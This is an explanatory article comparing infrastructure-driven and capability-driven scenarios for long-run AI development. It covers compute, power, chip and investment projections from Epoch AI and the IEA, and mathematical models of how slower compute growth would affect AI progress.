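# Infrastructure-driven and capability-driven scenarios for long-run AI development

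## What the two kinds of scenario are and where they differ

Scenarios for the long-run development of artificial intelligence describe how the technology, the industry that builds it and the politics around it might unfold over the coming years and decades. Governments, research institutes and independent writers produce them to test plans against futures that are hard to predict. The scenarios differ in many ways, and much of the difference comes from what they treat as the cause of events. Infrastructure-driven scenarios start with chips, electricity, capital and rivalry between the states that control them, and work out from these how capable AI systems can become, and when. Capability-driven scenarios start with better algorithms, AI that carries out AI research, and the success or failure of efforts to make such systems safe, and treat investment and hardware as consequences.

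### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect many forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation. In early 2026, users of the prediction website Metaculus put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) at about 2033. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a similar but more demanding milestone.

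A scenario has no probability attached to it. Climate researchers have worked with scenarios for decades and have the clearest vocabulary for them. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and scenarios together as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". A projection falls between a scenario and a forecast. It is a model's estimate of one element of the future, such as electricity demand in 2030, and it becomes a forecast when its author calls it the most likely outcome.

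People often blur these terms. The IPCC noted that some studies use "scenario" for what is really a best guess. Similarly, readers can easily mistake a story with specific dates, such as AI 2027, for a forecast, even though it splits into two alternative endings. The difference matters because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. A story that depends on five independent steps, each 80% likely, has a 33% chance of coming true. It will probably fail as a forecast, but it may still be a good scenario if it exposes a weakness in somebody's plans. Sarma and colleagues make this case with a comparison to defense planning, where planners prepare for an attack they consider unlikely because the consequences would be grave.

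Scenario planners usually build their scenarios from variables. In a common method described by Convergence Analysis, a research organization that works on AI scenarios, planners take two variables, give each two extreme values, and examine the four combinations. They call a suitable variable a critical uncertainty, meaning that it is both highly important and highly uncertain. Adding more variables quickly makes the exercise unmanageable. In a study of European competition law that Convergence Analysis discusses, Hua and Belfield used a handful of variables whose values combine in 486 ways, so they examined the variables mostly one at a time. One variable was the relative importance of algorithms, compute and data as inputs to AI progress. Infrastructure-driven and capability-driven scenarios differ largely in how they set that variable.

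### Compute, efficiency and capability

Compute is the computing work that goes into developing and running AI systems, or the chips that do the work. Researchers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step. Developers use it in three ways:

- Training compute produces a model. A large training run might take 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Experiment compute tests research ideas, mostly on smaller models. A thousand tests of 10²³ FLOP each cost as much as that one large run.
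- Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or as research agents inside the company. By the accounting in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a model performs about two operations per token (a fragment of a word) for each parameter in use, with some extra work for long texts. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore spends roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a 1,000-token answer, and 500 billion such answers use as much compute as the training run.

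R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses for research and training, including running its research agents. It excludes compute used to serve customers. Studies of "compute" may count different uses, in which case their figures are not comparable.

AI progress depends on better methods as well as chips. Software efficiency is the capability that a unit of compute yields with current algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) approaches it in two ways, as the fall in training compute needed for a fixed level of capability and as the rise in capability at a fixed level of compute. If last year's methods needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and this year's need 3 × 10²⁵, efficiency has tripled.

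Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective compute as training compute times the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. If a company raises its training compute from 1 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. A rival that doubles its training compute and makes its methods six times as efficient also grows its effective compute twelvefold. Their models should be about equally capable, though the first company's growth came mostly from chips and the second's mostly from research. A chart of effective compute alone therefore cannot show whether the world is in an infrastructure-driven or a capability-driven scenario. The extreme capability-driven case is software-only acceleration, in which the stock of chips stays fixed while AI-made research raises efficiency,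 and the better AI that results speeds up the next round of research.

A widely used measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It reflects the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. The evaluation organization METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

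The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on that update, the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time has shortened to 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 of the tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples of the horizon do not mean equal progress.

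### What each kind of scenario treats as the cause

In an infrastructure-driven scenario, AI capability advances only as fast as chips, power, capital and access to supply chains allow. The scenario depends on how much money investors will commit, how many chips the factories can make, and how soon the grid can power them. It also depends heavily on lead times, the delays between deciding to build a data center, power plant or chip factory and using it. If a power plant takes five years, decisions made in 2026 limit what AI developers can train in 2031.

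In a capability-driven scenario, both advances in what AI can do and the quality of its governance determine how AI develops, while infrastructure follows or matters less. For example, a new method might make models more useful, so that customers pay for them and the revenue funds data centers. Alternatively, AI agents might take over much of the research and raise efficiency faster than any construction program could match.

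The contrast is analytical, and most real scenarios mix the two, as does the recent history of the industry. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Useful models brought in revenue and investment, which paid for chips, which in turn produced better models. An account that names a single cause has to pick a starting point in this loop. The relative importance of infrastructure and capability can also change over time. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production, and the infrastructure-driven account would describe them better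 than it does now.

Even research depends on chips, since researchers must test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experiment compute count equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. If AI makes researchers nine times as productive and the supply of chips for experiments does not change, discovery speeds up threefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scale. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from using more compute, although this estimate rests on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

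Geopolitics usually affects AI development through infrastructure. A state that wants to hold back a rival can refuse to sell it chips, or the machines that make chips, and a state with plentiful electricity can attract data centers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But spies who steal a model's parameters move capability across a border without moving any chips.

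Safety and governance affect what developers train, what they release and what other people trust. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the first of these with two imaginary company disclosures. Research on stronger capabilities takes 66% of the company's compute if there is no agreement to slow down. Under an agreement, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. A regulator could bring about that change without altering the physical infrastructure. Release matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on sufficient hardware, and the developer cannot take them back. A hospital that doubts a model's reliability will not use it, however many chips are available. Some governance decisions, such as a legal cap on training compute, work through infrastructure.

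### A slowdown in 2029, told twice

If AI progress slowed sharply in 2029, new models would appear less often and improve on the old ones by less than customers expected. Sarma and colleagues write that a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash, or regulation could cause such a slowdown. Two of these causes are enough to show how differently the same slowdown can be interpreted.

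In one infrastructure-driven scenario, a shortage of power limits how much computing AI developers can use. By 2028 the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, so they can no longer grow by taking a larger share. Factories keep delivering chips, but new power plants and grid connections are late, so finished chips sit in storage. Customers want far more computing than anyone can supply, so developers raise the price of their best models, move ordinary users to smaller ones and cut back on experiments. Milder versions of this have already happened. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours in 2026, and that OpenAI began closing its video product while demand for its coding assistant surged.

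In a capability-driven scenario, the data centers open on time, but progress in the models slows. Developers spend $10 billion or more on single training runs. Scores on familiar tests still rise slowly, but the new models hardly improve on unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, or long chains of reasoning. Developers have used up most good human-written text, and the artificial data they use instead helps less than they had hoped. Customers see little reason to pay for the upgrade, and investors then cancel the next round of data centers.

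| What to observe | Shortage of power | Limit of current methods |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest training runs | Levels off | Keeps growing at first |
| Gain from each tenfold increase in training compute | About the same as before | Smaller than before |
| Price of renting chips | Rises | Falls once demand disappoints |
| Familiar tests and unfamiliar tasks | Progress slows on both | Familiar tests improve, unfamiliar tasks stall |
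| Developers with spare electricity | Pull ahead | Slow down with the rest |

The improvement from each tenfold increase in training compute is probably the most informative of these. Training compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months; if a power shortage cuts growth to 1.5-fold a year, it takes nearly six years. The increase would still bring its usual improvement after that delay, whereas if current methods have reached a limit, it would come on schedule but bring little improvement.

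Slower growth in software efficiency would be weak evidence for either scenario, because exhausted methods would cause it, and so would a power shortage that left researchers too little compute for experiments. Observers would also need to look early. If methods reached a limit, investors would stop building, and by 2031 the idle construction sites might look like the original cause of the slowdown. If credit tightened instead, compute would grow little and rental prices would be low, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring as much progress as before.

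A government that wants progress to resume during a power shortage would need to speed up permits, add generation and grid connections, and perhaps set rules on who gets scarce compute. Export controls would probably be more effective in this scenario, because a rival would find it harder to buy replacements elsewhere. Power plants take years to build in plain view, so a government more worried about safety could estimate roughly when the shortage would ease and have tests and rules ready by then.

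If methods are the limit, more power plants would add little and could be underused. Sarma and colleagues associate this view with public funding for a wider range of AI approaches, governance of the narrower systems that already exist, and restraint in spending on preparations for AGI. Caps on compute would also have less effect, since compute would no longer be what holds developers back. Such a slowdown might end with little warning. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimated that developers could have made half of them with only eight H100s, a high-end AI chip from 2022. These innovations improved the current approach, and developing a new one may take far more compute. If it does not, a government that monitors only large data centers could miss the discovery that restarts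 progress.

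## Projections of chips, electricity and investment

Infrastructure-driven scenarios usually start from a resource projection, an estimate of how much computing the supply of chips, electricity and money will allow by a given year. Analysts extend the recent growth of training compute to estimate how much developers will want. They then estimate the largest training run that the likely supply of each input could support. The smallest of these estimates is the projection, because a training run needs every input.

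Analysts can convert electricity into the size of a training run in FLOP by multiplying the power in watts by the length of the run in seconds and by the FLOP that the hardware performs per joule. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, used Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B as its reference point. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. Including cooling and other equipment, the cluster drew about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts in total. At roughly 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, that comes to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger run takes more power, more time or more efficient hardware, so analysts have to forecast all three.

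### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At that rate, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. This is about the same increase as from GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote rudimentary text, to GPT-4.

Such a run would be 5,000 times the size of Llama's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt, and all American data centers together used about 20 on average at the time.

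Epoch AI estimated the capacity of US data centers at 40 gigawatts and assumed it would grow 15% a year, reaching about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Websites, ordinary cloud services and other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-equipped company held a third of the AI capacity and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run would need. Epoch AI made similar estimates for other inputs and gave a wide range for each.

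| Limit | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum time for each successive step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

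The chip estimate depended more on packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, which were both scarce, than on making the processors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had to package each processor together with this memory. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow between 30% and 100% a year.

It estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually enlarge the model along with its data, so 30 times the data supports 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images, video and audio could raise that figure considerably. Latency is also a limit, because each update to a model has to finish before the next begins, so a training run of fixed length can fit only a limited number of updates.

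Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. The method tends to overestimate what is feasible, because a run needs every input at once. If power, chips and data each had an independent 80% chance of being sufficient, all three would be sufficient only about half the time. But Epoch AI deliberately assumed only the growth that utilities and independent analysts were already forecasting. It left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run requires.

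### The 2025 report for Google DeepMind

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, takes continued growth as its baseline and looks for a convincing reason why it would stop. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest runs in 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest in 2025. The hardware for such a run would cost around $200 billion. The power demand of the largest runs had been growing 2.1-fold a year and would reach about 10 gigawatts.

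The power figure is sensitive to its starting point. At 2.1-fold annual growth, the largest run in 2030 would need about 4 gigawatts if the largest run in 2025 drew 100 megawatts, and about 16 gigawatts if it drew 400.

The 2025 report projects that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use 10 gigawatts, whereas the 2024 study projected 6 gigawatts for a run twice as large. Shorter runs probably explain most of the difference. In 2024 Epoch AI expected runs to lengthen to about 216 days. By 2025 reports suggested that they had settled at around two months, because a developer whose run takes too long risks losing to a rival who starts later with better methods. The larger run would use about 1,300 gigawatt-days of energy (6 gigawatts for 216 days) and the smaller one 600 (10 gigawatts for 60 days), so the energy per FLOP is nearly the same. A developer short of power could therefore train for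 longer, but its methods would be older.

The growth rates pose a more serious difficulty. According to *AI in 2030*, the world's installed AI computing power was growing only 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the largest training runs. According to the report, this was possible because a single run used about 2.5% of installed capacity, which left room to grow. But if runs grow fourfold a year, one run would take up 40% of the world's AI capacity by 2030, and if they grow fivefold, one run would take up all of it before 2030. The 2024 study had assumed that the leading company could devote only 26% of American AI capacity to one run. Either total capacity has to grow faster than 2.3-fold a year, or the growth of training runs has to slow by about 2030.

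In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a shorter version of the report, Epoch AI itself was less concerned, judging that electricity was unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that the problem looked solvable afterward. It considered investment the largest uncertainty.

### What companies had built by late 2026

The training runs in both projections are still years away, so events up to late 2026 can test only the estimates of inputs. The estimates for electricity were too low. The 2024 study started from 3 gigawatts of AI data centers in North America at the end of 2023 and allowed for about 30 in the United States by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a running collection of findings, puts AI capacity worldwide at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. If power follows the distribution of chips, about 22 of those gigawatts were in the United States. The counting methods differ,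 but these figures imply that about 70% of the projected growth happened in two of the seven years.

*AI in 2030* also underestimated AI's total electricity use. It projected that AI would use about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, or roughly 320 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 TWh, so the 30 gigawatts in place at the end of 2025 would use about 260 TWh a year at full load, or about 160 TWh at the 60% average load that Dominion, a Virginia utility, reports for its data centers.

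The record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 the record was about 300 megawatts, held by Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee. At this pace, the record would pass 1 gigawatt around the end of 2026 and reach 5 gigawatts in late 2028, the top of the 2024 study's range of possible values for 2030. In November 2026 the largest data center was Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

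Planned data center capacity far exceeds what has been built. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center program, had 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites under construction. Abilene was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts during 2026, and the whole program was projected to have more than 9 gigawatts in 2029, thirty times what was already running.

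Chip production has roughly matched the 2024 study's projections. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Part of that growth comes from better chips. Nvidia's B100 came a year and a half after the H100 and has about 1.7 times its performance, an improvement of about 40% a year. After accounting for this, the number of chips grew roughly 75% a year, within the projected range of 30% to 100%. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Analysts had expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

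### Electricity demand through 2030 and beyond

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, projects electricity use for all data centers, including those that don't run AI. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an IEA report from earlier in 2026, projects that consumption will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published on November 19, 2026, has a slightly higher figure of roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That figure is for the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies that governments have adopted or announced, and is equivalent to an average demand of about 114 gigawatts.

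Carbon dioxide emissions from data centers rise by 70% over the same period, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). This is less than the growth in electricity use, which implies somewhat cleaner power on average. Cooling is a larger source of new energy demand than data centers, accounting for over 40% of the growth to 2035 in all three of the IEA's scenarios, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese news report. The difficulty with data centers is their concentration. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large "AI factories" have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, comparable to the demand of Great Britain.

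The IEA expects much slower growth than Epoch AI does. Its central projection has AI-focused data centers tripling their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, or growing about 25% a year. *AI in 2030* projected that AI's total energy demand would grow 60% a year, or tenfold in five years. By the IEA's own count, actual growth in 2025 was 50%, so its projection requires a sharp slowdown. The agency expects one because supply-chain shortages make more aggressive projections less likely in the near term, though it says growth could be higher after 2030. Its satellite tracking of AI factories found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared in construction.

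Growth of 60% a year cannot continue for long. Suppose that AI data centers in the United States grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. That is growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months, and at the same rate they would reach 500 gigawatts in 2035. The first five years would add 45 gigawatts, including about 18 in the last year. That is a large addition, but American companies added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010.

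In the next five years the country adds 450 gigawatts, about 185 of them in 2035. US power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. At 60% of their 500-gigawatt capacity, the data centers would use 300 gigawatts, well over half of that output. According to the 2024 study, anything beyond about 100 gigawatts would be an unprecedented effort, and this trend passes 100 in 2032. The example also starts too low. Epoch AI's figures suggest 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the same growth from there would reach 50 gigawatts in late 2027 and 500 in late 2032.

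### Why larger investments take longer

An AI company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but if it needs a hundred million, it has to wait for somebody to build a chip factory. In an essay on why compute growth may slow, Epoch AI collected the lead times for investments of different sizes.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
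| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait. Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in steps, because committing to a thousandfold increase at the start would be ruinous if the resulting models earned too little. Investors would pay for a larger cluster, wait for the models trained on it to reach customers, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next cluster. Each of these rounds takes longer as clusters grow, a delay that would matter little if investors committed all the money at the start.

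OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. A rough calculation gives a similar date. If the first 2.2-fold increase takes one year, and each later one takes four months longer than the one before, the value of OpenAI's compute reaches $33 billion after one year, $160 billion after four and $770 billion after more than eight. It passes $1 trillion in the tenth year.

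Sales of computing power were still growing 2.5-fold a year in late 2026, so the totals did not yet show a slowdown. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because investors had decided on much of that capacity a year or more earlier, when clusters were smaller. Individual companies can also postpone the slowdown by devoting a larger share of their chips to training, which Epoch AI thought could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

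A better objection is that lead times are not fixed. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, while similar projects typically take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government could pay to speed everything up. Investors may also learn to predict a model's revenue from its test results instead of waiting for its release. Epoch AI concedes that the delay per tenfold increase could be half its estimate, but it still expects growth to slow. The strongest part of its case is the time it takes to build new chip factories. Between 2010 and 2020, building one in the United States took about two and a half years on average, not counting permits, and no AI company has shown that it can do this in a few months.

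### Money as a limit

The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. Five companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. If their spending kept rising by 75% a year, it would reach about $6.6 trillion in 2030. According to Morales, the IEA's November outlook associates the doubling of data center demand with $4 trillion in spending. If that sum covers 2027 to 2030, it averages $1 trillion a year, only about 40% above 2026 spending.

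Until recently these companies could pay for data centers out of their profits. The IEA considers the investments too large for that now and expects the pace of construction to depend on capital markets, and therefore on interest rates and investor sentiment.

Investment can fall faster than the other inputs. A power plant takes years to build and then runs for decades, but lenders can change their minds in a week, so a smooth curve is a poor guide to future investment. Epoch AI bases its case for continued spending on developers' revenue, which had been growing about threefold a year. It argues that at that rate revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify clusters costing $100 billion or more. A company that borrows in expectation of such growth may have trouble repaying even if its revenue doubles each year.

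### Whether electricity is the tightest limit

The case that electricity will hold AI back is mainly about the grid. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI noted that American transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, that new power plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, and that transformers could take two years to arrive. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects were waiting in connection queues worldwide. According to the IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, annual spending on grids, now about $400 billion, would have to rise 50% by 2030. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 essay, however, that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think.

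The relative costs of chips and power support Epoch AI's side. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024, so the chips for a 1-gigawatt data center cost nearly $18 billion. A gas power plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $0.9 billion per gigawatt. AI companies can therefore pay several times the usual price for electricity with little effect on their total costs. However, Epoch AI expected power to reach 40% of the cost of chips by 2030, as the cost per computation falls faster than the energy per computation.

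Several American developers have begun to bypass the grid by building gas plants next to their data centers. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. About a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building. Without the grid as backup, a plant needs spare generators, and the IEA calculates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than they use. At 2024 prices, this raises the cost of the gas plant for a 1-gigawatt site to between $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion, which is less than a tenth of the cost of the chips.

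Equipment is a greater obstacle than money. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers cannot keep up, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is always the faster way to get power. An AI data center's load can also swing by more than half its capacity within a second. Gas plants cannot easily follow such swings, so the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes on-site batteries as a critical technology.

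Efficiency gains only partly offset the growth in AI's electricity demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but people keep moving to more demanding tasks. Generating video or running an agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but computing power grows 2.5-fold, so the electricity demand of new chips still grows about 1.8-fold a year.

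Developers can also split training across many data centers, each of which processes its own portion of the data and exchanges results with the others after every update. The 2024 study calculated that signals would take about 0.11 seconds per update to travel around an 11,000-kilometer loop of American data centers, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Epoch AI expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first, which suggests that they can still find enough power for them.

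Building data centers abroad gives access to other grids, and the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects countries that can supply power quickly, cheaply and securely to have an advantage. Building abroad also brings other risks. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of compute, but could slow data center expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

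Electricity seems more likely to delay AI development than to cap it, at least until about 2030. Companies have repeatedly found more electricity than analysts expected, and grid operators can free up some capacity. The IEA estimates that reforms could connect up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues, and it recommends faster connections for data centers that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short. Chips may well be the tighter limit for now. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least through the end of 2027. After 2030, the case that electricity will be a fixed limit becomes much stronger, because a trend like the one from 50 to 500 gigawatts requires yearly additions far larger than any the United States has built.

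### From inputs to capability

A projection of inputs can show that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP is possible, but not what the resulting model could do. *AI in 2030* acknowledges this. Once models have begun to make progress on a test, their scores usually improve predictably with compute. While they still score no better than chance, nobody can tell how much more compute they need to start improving. Even on GPQA, a familiar set of PhD-level science questions, differences in training compute account for only 45% of the variation in models' scores. The rest must come from new methods, better data and other differences between the models. Estimating how much a slowdown in compute growth would hold back capability requires mathematical models of AI progress.

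The same chips can also produce different results depending on how a company divides them between training and inference. Evidence so far suggests that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace about a tenfold increase in inference compute. In Epoch AI's example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get work of the same quality with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A forecast of total compute would not show this fivefold difference.

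Changes in training methods are even harder to predict from trends in compute. In late 2024, developers began to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models that reason at length before they respond. Inference compute suddenly became far more useful, and scores on several tests jumped. Epoch AI defends its approach by pointing out that many researchers had expected something similar, and that the technique worked only once models were large enough. It also accepts that progress could be faster than it projects if AI automates AI research.

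Revenue from useful models pays for the next round of chips, so a projection of inputs also depends on an assumption about capability. If the models of 2028 are less useful than expected, the chip factories and power plants projected for 2030 may never be funded.

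## Mathematical models of what happens when compute growth slows

If compute grows more slowly, developers train smaller models than they had planned. They also run fewer experiments, so better methods arrive later. Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models that combine the two effects, with estimates ranging from AI progress slowing in strict proportion to compute to hardly slowing at all. The estimates differ mostly because of different assumptions about how far AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

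The earliest of these models measured progress mainly by compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much, and her median date was about 2050. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework of 2023 added a feedback loop in which AI that automates part of the economy speeds up the development of better AI. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one of his main questions was how much more compute it takes to train an AI that can automate the whole economy than one that can automate 20% of it. His best guess was that developers would take about three years to get from the 20% level to full automation. Both models rank AI systems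 by effective compute alone.

### Why the time horizon might follow compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a simple rule for how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. The model's four quantities are the horizon H, training compute C, experiment compute X and software efficiency A.

The horizon depends on effective compute, A × C. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

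growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

These growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor. Halving the rate therefore means taking the square root of the factor, so fourfold yearly growth (a rate of 1.39) becomes twofold growth (a rate of 0.69).

Software efficiency follows a standard economic model of research:

growth of A = constant × X^λ ÷ A^β.

The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If A grows too fast, the difficulty term in the denominator grows faster than the experiment term and A's growth slows; if A grows too slowly, its growth speeds up. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X, where the two terms grow equally fast.

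If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and X both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute. This gives

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate, which implies that γ was roughly constant. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will be proportional to compute's. Suppose R&D compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold. Its logarithmic growth rate halves, so the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 14. Over five years, a one-hour horizon would then grow to about 20 hours instead of about 380.

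Separate estimates of these quantities are reasonably consistent. The Epoch AI essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the growth rate of OpenAI's compute spending at 1.3 and that of software efficiency at 1.1. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.45 for γ, the horizon should double every 7.6 months, close to the measured 7 months.

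They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, to test whether γ is constant. Models in a family share nearly the same methods and differ mainly in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope in both families. They inferred most models' horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

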